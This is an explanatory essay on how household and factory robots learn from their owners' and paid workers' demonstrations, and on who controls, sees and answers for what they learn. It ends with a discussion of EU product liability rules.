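Even trained teachers can't see what their robot has learned so far, and watching it work is not always enough to find out. In *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, Gombolay cites evidence that people can get worse at teaching when the robot's attempts are their only feedback.

A preview can show the teacher what the robot is about to do. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) describes a system that displays such previews in the teacher's headset. If the robot has not determined whether a cup belongs on the top or bottom shelf, the headset draws a path from the gripper to each, and the paths change colour and transparency as the robot's estimate changes. The system also uses touch signals to prompt the teacher for input.

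Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, tested such displays with 12 people who corrected an arm as it assembled a chair. The robot learned from their interventions and counted as unsure when its several networks disagreed by more than a set amount. Each person taught it in three ways:

- **Behaviour only:** they watched the arm move.
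- **Screen:** a coloured ball marked where the arm would go next, green if the robot was confident and red if it was unsure.
- **Headset and wristband:** the same markers appeared in the room itself, and the wristband inflated to squeeze the person's wrist as the arm approached a point it was unsure about.

Without a display, people had only the arm's behaviour to go by, and they misread which chair leg it was going for in 35% of trials. With either display, they never made this mistake. Someone who misread the arm might "correct" it by moving it to another leg, teaching it about a part of the job it wasn't doing. The robot also learned to place the legs more accurately with the screen than with no display, and more accurately still with the headset and wristband. Habibian and colleagues did not test the headset and wristband separately, so the advantage over the screen could come from either.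 The 12 participants had an average age of 25, and eight had interacted with a robot before.

The ball's position and colour help the owner catch different mistakes. If all the networks wrongly agree on the cupboard above the sink, the ball will be green, but it will also appear above the sink, so the owner can see the error before the arm moves. If the robot displayed only its confidence, she would have no warning.

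Other systems in the review pick out the moments in a task when a wrong action would do the most damage and show the teacher what the robot would do then. The teacher can't keep track of too many such moments, but seeing too few may give her a false picture of the policy. Habibian and colleagues also point out that researchers usually try to reduce how often a person has to help. Helping less often also gives the teacher fewer chances to see what the robot has learned.

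### Robots that ask for lessons

A robot can also choose the next lesson. Many systems ask for help wherever they are most uncertain, which can make the teacher jump from one part of the task to another. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot that asks for easy lessons before hard ones. After one complete demonstration, it practises from positions close to the goal and requests demonstrations that start there. It then moves to starting positions further from the goal. A robot learning to put away cups would start its first lessons with the cup just in front of the shelf and its last with the cup still in the dishwasher.

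Twenty-six people used a joystick to teach a simulated arm to push a cube past an obstacle. Half taught a robot that asked for easy demonstrations before hard ones, and half taught one that chose its requests based on how uncertain it was. Each person had to give ten successful demonstrations. People teaching the easy-to-hard robot finished in about 60% less time, with a median of 5 failed attempts instead of 11. They were probably faster partly because the cube had less distance to travel when it started near the goal. They did not find the work any less demanding, perhaps because many people disliked the joystick.

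The participants chose ten demonstrations themselves before the robot's requests and ten more afterwards. About 54% of the easy-to-hard group said they ordered the second set from easy to hard. Robots trained on the second set had a median success rate of 90% in this group and 0% in the other. On a new task with a second obstacle, the medians were 45% and 0%.

These figures exaggerate how much people learned about teaching, because Hou and colleagues trained each group's robots with the algorithm that group had used. The easy-to-hard algorithm also did much better with an expert's demonstrations (100% against about 40% on the first task). The change within each group is a fairer measure. The median improvement was 15 percentage points for the easy-to-hard group and zero for the other. Fifteen points is a useful gain from ten requests, but ten of the 26 participants had extensive experience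 with machine learning, and only eight had none.

Choosing a starting position doesn't tell the teacher what to pay attention to. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. She always keeps the cup upright, but her distance from a laptop varies. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The demonstrations can't settle this. In the robot's model of her, each feature of the task affects her behaviour through

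(how much attention she paid to it) × (how much it matters to her)

If she paid no attention to the laptop, the product is zero even if the laptop matters a great deal to her. The product is also zero if she paid full attention but doesn't care about laptops. The data depend only on the product, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish these two cases.

The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot and asks about them. It judges how much variation is a lot by comparing it with simulated demonstrations in which the feature did or didn't matter. It then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests new demonstrations with that in mind. If the distance still varies, the teacher probably doesn't care about it. Merker and colleagues tested this with a physical arm and found that people gave more informative demonstrations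 after such an explanation than with no guidance or after just watching the robot.

This method could conflict with the King's training. A person who has learned to follow the same path every time will pass the laptop at about the same distance whether or not she cares about it. A robot that infers what she cares about from low variation might then infer that she cares about everything. Neither group tested this combination, but the possible conflict suggests that what counts as good teaching depends on the learner.

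### Discarding and reweighting poor demonstrations

Software can also try to reduce the harm done by bad lessons after the teacher has gone. One way is to give each recorded example its own weight w when training the policy π, so that training minimises

the sum of w × ‖π(o) − a‖² over all recorded pairs (o, a)

*Filtering* sets the weight w to 0 for examples that seem bad and to 1 for the rest. *Reweighting* allows values in between, so a shaky demonstration can still have some influence on training. The weights are hard to choose because the software can't observe what the teacher intended. It can check whether a demonstration resembles the others, whether its movements are predictable, or whether the robot performs better when trained without it.

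Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that filtering demonstrations increases the collection time for each one kept. The increase is large if most demonstrations come from beginners. Their novices who saw the robot's real hand succeeded in 53% of attempts, so they would need about 188 attempts to collect 100 successes. If a filter then rejected half of the successes as inconsistent, they would need about 375.

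Filtering out unusual demonstrations can also remove what the owner wanted to teach. Suppose she puts 28 cups on the shelf by the kettle and twice puts the child's cup on a low shelf. The filter would discard those two demonstrations. The robot would look more consistent in tests, but the child couldn't reach the cup. Giving the two demonstrations less weight does less damage, but if each counts for only a tenth, they may still have too little influence. The software would do better to ask her about them before removing them.

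Merker and colleagues' system uses the teacher's answer to set the weights. It treats the original demonstrations as weak evidence about the laptop but still relies on them for keeping the cup upright. A filter that keeps or discards whole demonstrations can't account for one that is poor in one respect and good in another. But to avoid asking people irrelevant questions, the system first uses a language model to pick out the features that are likely to matter. If the owner cares about something unusual, the robot may never ask about it.

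Some methods repair bad input instead of discarding it. MIND MELD, which Gombolay describes, uses calibration tasks to identify each person's habitual errors, such as correcting too late or too strongly, and then adjusts their later corrections to compensate. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) reports that this improved the quality of people's corrections by 63%. A related system tells people about their habits so that they can improve. The adjustment assumes that people have the same habits when they teach the robot as they did during calibration. If the owner reacts late in a driving exercise but waits deliberately before correcting the robot at home, the software may alter a correction that was already right.

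Another method in Gombolay's overview separates what all the teachers have in common from what is particular to each one. For example, everyone in a family might put cups on a shelf, but one person always turns the handles to the right. The software can learn from everyone to put cups on the shelf and store the handle direction as that person's style. This keeps a preference that a filter might discard, as long as the person shows it consistently enough to distinguish it from chance.

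Losey proposes building the tolerance into the learning rule itself. Let e be the difference between the policy's current numbers and the right ones, g the direction of change suggested by the teacher's examples, and α the size of the update. The new difference is e − αg, which is smaller than the old one if

α‖g‖² < 2(e · g)

The right-hand side is positive if the lesson points at least roughly in the right direction, so a wobbly demonstration can still improve the policy if the update is small enough. No choice of α makes up for a lesson that points the wrong way. Designers can't check the condition directly because the right numbers are unknown in practice. They have to build in general expectations instead, such as that the robot shouldn't hit things, so here too someone other than the owner influences what the robot learns.

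### Training and the promise to non-experts

An owner might object to training because she bought a teachable robot to avoid taking a course. If only trained people can teach the robot well, it no longer serves non-experts.

Sun and colleagues report their trainees' practice as 90 demonstrations rather than in hours. At around 20 seconds each, that would be half an hour of movement, or perhaps two hours with breaks and time to put the object back. The trainees would still count as non-experts, since they learned nothing about neural networks or programming, and an engineering degree takes thousands of hours. For someone like Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day recording demonstrations, two hours of practice would take a quarter of one day.

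At home, teaching the robot may be a bigger burden than the training. The trained participants still needed 30 demonstrations for each fruit. The 150 demonstrations for five fruits took about 50 minutes of movement, on the same assumption, and the robot failed about one time in seven. An owner who wanted to teach the robot about cups, bowls and pans might accept a short course but refuse to repeat every movement 30 times.

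The training also still depends on experts, who chose the path, the sides of the object to grip, the permitted tilt and the reference speed, all for one robot and workspace. If every new task needed its own cues, the owner would depend on engineers as much as before. The cube and fruit results suggest that new tasks may not need their own cues, since people applied what they had learned to objects for which nobody had designed any. A manufacturer could perhaps supply one set of exercises with each robot and leave the owner to teach her own tasks. So far, the evidence comes from reaching for, lifting and placing small objects, not from pouring, wiping or folding.

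The training would suit some owners better than others. A person with a strong tremor may never be able to keep her hand inside the tube, however long she practises. She could instead answer a robot's questions or use software that has learned to compensate for her movements. If manufacturers relied on training alone, they would exclude some of the people who most need a robot's help.

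## How much of the robot's behaviour the user decides

When engineers design a training course for owners or a filter for bad demonstrations, they influence what a robot learns in a kitchen they will never see. The hope behind teachable robots is still that the owner decides. Baraka and colleagues write that such systems "inherently grant significant control to the end user". The reasoning has three steps:

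1. Robots will need adapting to each place they work in and each person they work for.
2. The people there can do the adapting themselves, by teaching.
3. Whoever adapts a robot's behaviour decides it.

If all of this is right, teaching moves part of a robot's design from engineers to users. But even if a robot needs adapting, someone other than its owner could do it, and an owner who does it herself could still decide little about how the robot behaves.

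### Will robots need adapting to each home?

Baraka and colleagues think that robots will always need some adapting, and they fear that the search for a general-purpose robot is crowding out teachable ones. The shortage of data is only one of their doubts about that search. People also make mistakes, contradict one another and react late. Today's large models depend on workers to clean up such data, which nobody can do while a robot is learning in a kitchen. These models also take enormous computing power to train, and a robot can't always count on a connection to a data centre. Baraka and colleagues see a place for large models, but they want researchers to "do more with less", meaning less data, less computation and less human effort.

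Developers can answer with the history of language models. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) recounts that these models improved steadily as developers trained them on more data, and that their training datasets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If robots follow the same course, a model trained on data from a million kitchens should cope with a kitchen it hasn't seen. 1X (2026) says that this has begun. In January it announced a model for its humanoid NEO, trained on internet video and then on robot data. The company says the model can turn any request into a skill on demand, even with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar places.

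Other companies already sell robot labour that requires no teaching by the customer. According to ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026), DYNA Robotics says its robot can load washers, fold towels and do other whole jobs without human help, and that hotels, restaurants and laundromats already use the technology. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China's first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* describes robots that clean private homes for 74 yuan (about $10.70) per three-hour session. Their developer, X Square, says it built them to adapt to real-world conditions.

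Progress in homes has been slower than 1X expected. In October 2025, the company expected NEO to do most household tasks autonomously by 2026 (Fortune, 2025). A year later, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described it as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset. The Robot Report had doubted 1X's timetable because homes are cluttered and vary so much. But one missed date is weak evidence about what these models will do in a few years, and the companies are collecting data fast.

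The two sides are also partly talking about different kinds of adapting. More data can teach a robot to open any cupboard, but not what a particular owner prefers. A capable robot could copy the arrangement it finds in her cupboards, but she would still have to tell it when she changes her mind. With a good enough model, one sentence might be enough. Better models will therefore probably reduce teaching to something like explaining the house rules to a new cleaner. The owner would have much less work to do and would still decide the rules.

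Large models can also make teaching easier. Boston Dynamics uses a single policy to make its humanoid Atlas tie ropes, spread tablecloths and handle a 22-pound car tyre. The training process is the same for each task: "if you can demonstrate it, the robot can learn it". The company that sells a robot decides whether its owner can give it any demonstrations.

### What home robots let owners teach

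In July 2026, Mielnik expected 1X's home robot NEO to reach American homes at the end of the year, with remote operators controlling it at first (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that when an owner schedules a session for harder chores, the operator's work also helps train NEO's neural network. The owner therefore chooses which chores NEO practises in her home, while the operator shows it how to do them.

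Weave, another Californian company, sells a laundry-folding robot called Isaac 0 for about $8,000. Jungco (2026) reports in *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* that Weave updates the robot's AI every week and that remote specialists step in when the robot gets stuck. According to New Atlas, such a correction takes five to ten seconds. Owners of Weave's tidying robots can do more, but only by giving orders and programming. Weave says that its original Isaac takes voice and text commands and runs automations that its owner programs in an app. According to Humanoid.Guide, owners of the newer Isaac 1 schedule clean-ups or request them on demand, and the robot gets new abilities through software updates.

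Tau's customers in San Francisco hire a robot by the hour. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* gives the price as $30 and says the pilot is open to 1,000 households. The company's chief executive told KTVU that each humanoid is "jointly controlled by a human operator and AI" (*Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*). Tau had only eight humanoids and used most of them for development. By September it had a waiting list, according to Min's *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026).

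None of these accounts mentions a way for the owner to demonstrate a task, correct the robot or compare two attempts so that it learns from her. If she dislikes how Isaac 0 folds her shirts, she can complain and hope that a later update changes it. Factories may be ahead of homes in this respect. *Data centers to factory floors* (Stevens, 2026) describes Walden Robotics, a company whose factory robots keep learning after installation and ask for help.

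For now, home robots need adapting, and the companies have kept most of that work for themselves. One likely reason is that a company can test one policy and send it to every customer. If each owner taught her own robot, thousands of different policies would be in use, and the company could not test them all.

### Users who adapt to the robot

Novices can teach a robot small tasks, especially after some training, so the companies' choice doesn't show that owners can't do it. But people sometimes change what they ask for to suit the robot.

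Stegner, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming*, watched 21 people use Tabula, a tablet program for giving a service robot new routines. The user speaks a command and draws a path on a map of the building, and the software fills in the missing steps. If someone says "put the groceries in the kitchen" and draws a line from the garage to the kitchen, the software adds a step for picking up the groceries in the garage and chooses a kitchen cabinet to put them in. After 26 minutes of video lessons, the participants created routines for a party, such as putting away a toy and showing guests to the bathroom. There was no robot in the room, so they could judge a routine only by the list of steps on the screen.

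Two participants adapted their requests to what they thought the robot could do more easily. Another four felt they had to make the real room match the software's assumptions. One of them said that if the software assumed there was a container somewhere, "it's your responsibility" to make sure the container is there. An owner with the same attitude might rearrange her shelves to suit her robot, or give up on the special place for the child's cup. Most participants didn't report adapting in either way, so the study shows that people can do this but doesn't show that it is common.

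Opinion was more evenly divided on the automatic help. Of the 20 people who commented on it, 11 liked it and 13 complained of losing control, including four who did both. One critic said a kitchen is a "big place" and wanted to specify where in it the groceries should go. Tabula's developers had divided the building into regions such as "kitchen" and "living room", and users could not specify a location more precisely. Of the seven people who knew no programming language, only one liked the help, although it was meant to make programming easier.

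### Goals, methods and limits

An owner may want to decide what the robot should achieve, how it should do it, and what it can learn from her. She has much more influence over some of these than others.

The user has more say over the robot's goals than over how it achieves them. Only she knows that her cups go by the kettle, and she can convey this with almost any teaching signal. She and the engineers both shape how the robot does the task. If she demonstrates it, she shows the robot a path and a way of gripping, but if she compares two attempts, she chooses between paths that the software generated. If she nudges the arm while a policy keeps part of the control, she determines only part of the movement. When she teaches in words, a language model fills in the details.

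The limits on what she can teach come almost entirely from the engineers. In symbols, teaching produces a policy

π = A(D, π₀)

where D is everything she has taught the robot, π₀ is the pre-trained model it came with, and A is the learning algorithm. She supplies D. Engineers choose A and π₀, and their choice of sensors and interface determines what D can contain. Each of these choices can put something out of her reach:

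| What engineers choose | A lesson that may fail as a result |
|---|---|
| Sensors | "Tip out only the mugs with water in them", if the robot can't see the water or feel the weight |
| Learning algorithm | "Keep the child's cup low", if a filter discards the only two demonstrations of it |
| Pre-trained model | "Keep drinks away from my laptop", if the model extends this to the kettle |
| Interface | "Put the groceries on the left", if the map shows the kitchen as a single place |

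A user can still have many choices within the limits of what a robot can learn and sense. If the robot can learn which shelf to use for each of five kinds of dishes, and there are eight shelves, she can choose among 8⁵ = 32,768 arrangements without any engineer knowing which one she wants. But if the robot can't sense heat, she can't teach it to leave the cups in the dishwasher until they have cooled.

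Baraka and colleagues suggest that researchers estimate the whole range of behaviours a robot can learn, for example by testing it with many simulated teachers. They recommend this for evaluating systems, but it would also help buyers, who can't currently tell from a feature list what they would be able to change.

Some limits on the user's control are deliberate. Baraka and colleagues compare the engineers' system to an online platform and the users' lessons to the content people post there. Engineers could block certain lessons, such as how to use a weapon, and add checks that stop the robot from carrying out dangerous instructions. The robot could also explain the danger to someone who had made an honest mistake. Few owners would object to these limits, but a manufacturer could use the same kind of check to keep the robot away from kitchen knives, and a professional cook who owned one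 would have no way to lift the ban. Baraka and colleagues accept that some cases will need human judgement. For a robot bought from a shop, the manufacturer would presumably make that judgement.

Whoever adapts a robot largely decides its goals, but has much less control over its methods and very little over the limits on its behaviour.

### Feeling in control

People may care about feeling in control of a robot as well as about how much they actually decide. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences a *sense of agency*. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people recruited at an American university to imagine owning each of four versions of the same household robot. For each version, participants answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 5, on topics including control, predictability and responsibility.

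Yang and colleagues then fitted a formula to the answers:

rating = 3.365 − 0.865a − 1.996t + 0.980at

Here a is 1 if the robot acts autonomously, and t is 1 if a third party programs or drives it. Each is otherwise 0. For an autonomous robot, the third party is the manufacturer.

| Version of the robot | a | t | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user drives it by remote control | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
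| It learns from the user's demonstrations | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| It is fully autonomous | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A professional drives it by remote control | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |

Letting the robot act by itself lowers the user's score by 0.9 points if she taught it, but makes almost no difference if a third party is in charge. Yang and colleagues conclude that people can hand over the work and keep much of their sense of agency, as long as they do the programming. The score is lowest for the version most like NEO's scheduled sessions, in which a stranger does the chores through the robot. The formula adds 1.25 points for users who trusted the operator, which raises that version's score to 2.6, about the same as for the robot they had taught.

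The result is encouraging for teachable robots, but the description of the taught robot was flattering. Participants read that it would do its tasks "in accordance with your preferences", which real lessons often fail to achieve. They also read that they could take over the controls whenever they were dissatisfied, so part of the advantage may come from the controller and not from the teaching. A score of 2.5 is also below the middle of the scale. None of the participants used a robot, all were aged 18 to 34, and 18 of the 21 were women. Tabula's users, who had a working tool, complained more about control than this survey would suggest.

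Participants also ranked the four versions for particular tasks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred the taught robot or the autonomous one. More than a third raised concerns about security or trust, and one would accept a remote operator for the plants only if the operator was "a plant person". For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, the most common first choice was to drive the robot themselves, and 43% ranked the taught robot above the professional operator. For making a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication after surgery, participants overwhelmingly wanted to drive the robot themselves, though some doubted they could do it well enough, and they ranked the autonomous version last. People seem least willing to rely on their own teaching where a mistake would be most serious.

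### People paid to teach robots

Paid workers, many of them non-experts, do much of the teaching for today's robots, and they may never own one. A San Francisco startup offered people $20 an hour to walk its robot dogs through the city, with no robotics experience required (Compton, 2026, *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs*). Physical Intelligence, which develops generalist models for robots, advertised operator jobs at $25 an hour plus benefits for eight-hour shifts, some of them overnight. Weekday's *Robotics Data Collection & Annotation* advertised a job driving humanoids in Santa Clara for $35 an hour, for people who can stand for several hours wearing equipment and carry 50 pounds.

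Physical Intelligence also asked for full use of both arms and hands. This requirement makes sense for the job, but it leaves people with motor impairments, who may need robots most, with little part in showing these models how to move.

The Miami Herald doesn't give a wage for Fernando Flores, who uses robot arms to pour coffee at Encord, but Encord charges its clients up to $1,000 for an hour of training data. The advertised wages of $25 to $35 are around 3% of that. The comparison is rough, because those wages come from other employers and Encord's price also has to cover equipment and discarded attempts. Wages may fall further as remote operation moves to cheaper places. Tutor Intelligence, which runs 100 robots in Massachusetts, has ten remote operators in Boston and the rest in Mexico and the Philippines. Encord's co-founder Ulrik Hansen also expects to move some remote operation to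 cheaper places.

*Uno de los trabajos del futuro en China* (Parolari, 2026) describes operators in Shenzhen, China, who wear headsets, body sensors and touch-feedback gloves to teach humanoids to fold clothes and restock shelves. Wei Xingfeng, a trainer at a factory in Zhejiang province, told 人民網日本語版 (*手取り足取りでロボットに「仕事」を教える体験とは？*, 2026) that a humanoid needs 700 repetitions of an action and ten hours of usable data before it gradually begins to work on its own. Wei is not a novice, having worked with industrial robot arms for years before he changed jobs.

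Other workers help train robots without ever touching one. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) reports that factory workers in India wear cameras that record how they do their jobs. The eventual aim is for robots to take over those jobs. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a startup that has gig workers film physical tasks, and says that its customers include three leading AI laboratories.

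A paid trainer can affect far more robots than an owner who teaches her own. If a thousand robots learn from Flores's recordings, they may all pick up something of the way he tilts a coffee pot. But he has less say over what those robots do than an owner has when she teaches her robot what to do with the cups. Encord and its clients decide what he practises and what counts as good data, and a recording is unusable if it contains more than three mistakes in a row within 15 seconds. His habits then mix with those of many other operators.

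### Who keeps the recordings and the policy

Weave is one of the clients that buy Encord's recordings. A movement an operator makes in Hayward could therefore help Isaac fold a customer's laundry across the bay, while the companies keep the recording and the policy. The reporting doesn't mention any operators who keep rights to their recordings or have a say in how a company uses them.

Owners are in a similar position, except that they pay. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better". Artificial Corner's *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop* quotes him as saying that people who buy NEO accept this bargain. An owner who schedules a session gets her bathroom cleaned, and 1X gets a recording it can use to improve all its customers' robots. She benefits from their recordings too, so the exchange isn't necessarily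 bad for her. But if she stopped being a customer, the company would still have what it had learned in her home.

Lessons that owners gave their own robots would raise the same issue. Baraka and colleagues imagine users sharing skills through the cloud, even between different kinds of robot. An owner might then be able to transfer her kitchen rules to a robot of another brand. Without this, the more she taught her robot, the harder it would be to switch.

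### What remote operators see

When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO, an operator controlled it for every task. Such operators see through the robot's cameras while controlling its body (Fortune, 2025), so they see the rooms they clean, including bathrooms. Børnich argues that this is safer than hiring a human cleaner, because 1X monitors its operators. However, a remotely operated session can leave video of the home on a company's servers, which a cleaner's visit normally doesn't.

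Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that 1X lets owners mark rooms as off limits and set the hours when an operator may connect, and that the company promises to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear. Weave says it collects no audio during its short corrections. Gatsby, a San Francisco cleaning service whose operator in one case worked from Mexico, had not fully explained what its operators can see or whether it stores video and maps, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*.

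These settings protect privacy but give the robot less to learn from. An operator can't show the robot how to make a bed in a bedroom that is off limits, so the robot has to learn that from other people's bedrooms. Blurring faces interferes less with learning, since a robot rarely needs to see a face to put away a cup. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred that remote operators see a filtered picture.

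If the owner taught the robot herself, no stranger would need to watch, but recordings of her lessons might still leave the house because training usually takes more computing power than a robot carries. Baraka and colleagues want each robot to learn on its own processor because it can't rely on a network connection. Such a robot could also keep the recordings at home. However, they note that the large models companies had announced for use on a robot's own hardware could make predictions there but not be trained there.

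## Who answers for what a user has taught

If a robot learns entirely inside its owner's kitchen, the lessons are private, but nobody checks them. Suppose the owner wants it to carry hot pans from the hob to the sink. It usually goes around the table, so she demonstrates a shorter route past the door to the hall thirty times, always when she is alone in the kitchen. Two months later, a visitor comes in from the hall as the robot passes with a frying pan, and the pan burns his arm.

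### Three contributions to one burn

| Who | What they contributed | What might have prevented the burn |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Chose the route, demonstrated it only in an empty kitchen, and let the robot work with a guest in the house | Demonstrations in which someone stands in the doorway and the robot waits |
| Maker | Chose the sensors, the learning algorithm and the safety limits, and sold the robot as teachable | A heat sensor, and a fixed rule that keeps hot things away from people |
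| Supplier of the pre-trained model | Shaped what the robot does when the lessons give it nothing to go on, such as when a person appears | Training the model to stop for people when it carries something hot |

Any one of the measures in the last column would probably have prevented the visitor's burn. All three parties therefore caused it, so working out who caused it doesn't settle who should answer for it.

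Different people usually develop, test and use ordinary software, but Baraka and colleagues point out that these roles overlap with teachable robots. The owner develops a skill when she demonstrates the route, tests it when she watches the first few trips, and uses it every evening after that. She is a poor tester because she mostly sees the robot in the conditions she taught it in. The maker can test the robot thoroughly before selling it, but it can't test the robot with the lessons owners will give it later.

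Baraka and colleagues start with the compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. They think its developers obviously aren't accountable for malicious code that someone else compiles, but they leave open who is accountable if errors in the compiler itself make sound code malfunction. A teachable robot can also do harm when the engineers and the user have each done their part correctly, because the algorithm's built-in assumptions may not fit the way the user teaches.

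The burn could easily be such a case. The owner assumed the robot would wait if somebody came through the door, as a person would. The algorithm fitted the policy to thirty demonstrations, and nobody came through the door in any of them.

### The maker as a platform

Baraka and colleagues compare robot makers to online platforms and users' lessons to posts. The comparison suits some lessons well. A maker can screen for attempts to teach a robot to use weapons, much as a platform looks for banned posts, and few people would blame the maker for the user's idea.

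The comparison with a platform that hosts users' posts suits the pan route less well. A platform shows a post more or less as its author wrote it, whereas the owner's recordings become behaviour only after the maker's algorithm has combined them with the supplier's model, so the maker is partly a co-author. A moderator can also judge a post by reading it, but thirty recordings of someone carrying a pan through an empty kitchen look harmless, because the danger depends on who walks in later.

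Under the comparison, makers would also face less liability than they do under European law. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a platform that merely connects traders with buyers is conditionally exempt from liability. The directive has no matching exemption for a company whose customers teach its robots.

Sharing skills through the cloud makes the comparison more apt but accountability harder to sort out, as Baraka and colleagues acknowledge. If the owner uploads her pan route and a stranger downloads it for a robot with a longer arm, that arm will stick out further into the doorway. The route was tolerable on her robot but is worse on the stranger's, and neither person has seen both the lesson and the second kitchen.

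### Mistaken, malicious and conflicting lessons

The owner made at most an honest mistake. A robot can point out that the route passes a door and ask whether people use it, and she would probably welcome the question.

A warning won't stop someone who wants to cause harm, such as an intruder who has broken into the robot's account. The manufacturer can make it harder for such people to teach the robot, but someone who demonstrated the doorway route in order to burn a housemate could produce recordings identical to the owner's. Software can't reliably detect a teacher's intentions, so the safeguards have to stop dangerous behaviour regardless of who taught it or why.

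Two sensible people can teach a robot conflicting lessons. Suppose the owner's partner worries about the door and demonstrates the long way around the table. Depending on how the robot learns, it may average the two routes and steer the pan into the table, or it may switch between them, which neither person taught it to do. The partner could then see it take the long route on Monday and wrongly expect the same on Tuesday.

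When a couple teaches a robot, its software could store who gave each lesson and ask them to choose when two lessons conflict. If the software treats all the recordings as one person's data, it can't distinguish a disagreement from a clumsy demonstration.

### Limits that teaching cannot change

The most dependable safeguard is a layer of control that learning can't change. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires something like this. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even while the machine is learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. A machine whose behaviour evolves on its own must also keep to its defined task and movement space. Control systems must withstand malicious attacks by outsiders that the maker could reasonably foresee.

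A limit on force would have done little for the visitor, because a hot pan burns at the lightest touch. A limit on speed helps by shortening the distance the robot needs to stop:

distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the robot's speed, t is its reaction time, and a is how quickly it slows down. Suppose it reacts in 0.2 seconds and slows by 1 metre per second every second, because braking harder would throw hot oil out of the pan. From 1 metre per second, it stops within 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres. From half that speed, it needs 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.225 metres, about a third as much. That may still be too far if someone steps through a door right beside it.

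A limit on where the robot may carry hot pans could keep them out of the doorway, but the robot would have to detect that a pan is hot. The maker could instead prevent it from carrying any pans from the hob. This would be safe, but it would take away one of the chores an owner with weak hands might most want it to do.

### Checking, recording and undoing lessons

Before a new skill runs unsupervised, software could test it in simulation with people placed along the route, then prompt the owner to run a few trips with a cold pan. Such tests catch frequent faults better than rare ones. If the robot touched someone on 3% of trips, it would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 test trips without a touch (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean record over 100 trips can't rule out a rate just under 3%, which at one trip an evening would mean almost eleven accidents a year.

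The people in the tests also have to resemble the people the robot will meet in use. Baraka and colleagues describe this problem for a robot that guides someone with a visual impairment through the street. The robot can't train in advance with passers-by it will meet for a few seconds. The visitor was in much the same position as those passers-by.

One way to gain time for checks is to delay the robot's learning. According to Baraka and colleagues, today's automated driving systems collect the corrections drivers make when they overrule the car, and learn from them later. A household robot could work the same way, but its owner would have to wait for the lesson to take effect.

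Records help after an accident, but those required by the EU's Machinery Regulation may not show who taught the robot the behaviour involved. Machines must collect evidence of changes to their software or configuration. They must also keep a five-year log of interventions and safety-software versions and, if they are self-evolving, a one-year log of data on safety-related decisions. The two logs serve only to show authorities, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the rules. A more useful record would link each skill to its teacher, the recordings, the version of the pre-trained model and the checks it passed. It would also show who was in the room and when, which some people in the household may not want.

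If the robot stores a lesson as a written rule, the owner can easily undo it by deleting the rule. If the lesson changed the numbers in a neural network, deleting the recordings alone doesn't undo it. She can go back to the version from before the pan lesson, but she loses whatever she has taught in the two months since. Or the software can train a new policy on everything except the pan recordings. That keeps her other lessons, but the new policy may behave slightly differently, so somebody has to check it again.

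### Who may teach and who may overrule

A robot that can identify which family member to ask about cooking still needs a rule for whose instructions to follow when the family disagrees. Physiotherapy suggests a better starting point, since the physiotherapist prescribes and the patient only adapts what is prescribed. In a kitchen, this could mean that anyone may make the robot more cautious, but only some people may make it less so. The partner could then stop the robot from carrying hot pans through the doorway without first getting the others to agree. A child could stop the robot but couldn't teach it anything that involves the hob.

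The visitor should be able to stop the robot too. Similarly, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that, if a machine has several control positions, using one blocks the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops.

If everyone can add restrictions, one anxious or spiteful person can add so many that the robot does nothing, so someone needs the power to remove them. At home, that will probably be whoever set up the account, which gives that person power over the rest of the household that the others may never have agreed to.

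A café has a clearer hierarchy, but the employer may know less than the cooks about where people walk with their hands full. The café could let every worker add restrictions and have the head cook approve new skills. No one in the café should be able to change the fixed limits, not even the employer, who has a commercial reason to want faster robots.

### Liability in the European Union

The visitor's main claim would come under the European Union's new product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). After a correction published in May 2026, it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. The directive counts software as a product. The visitor would have to prove that the robot was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

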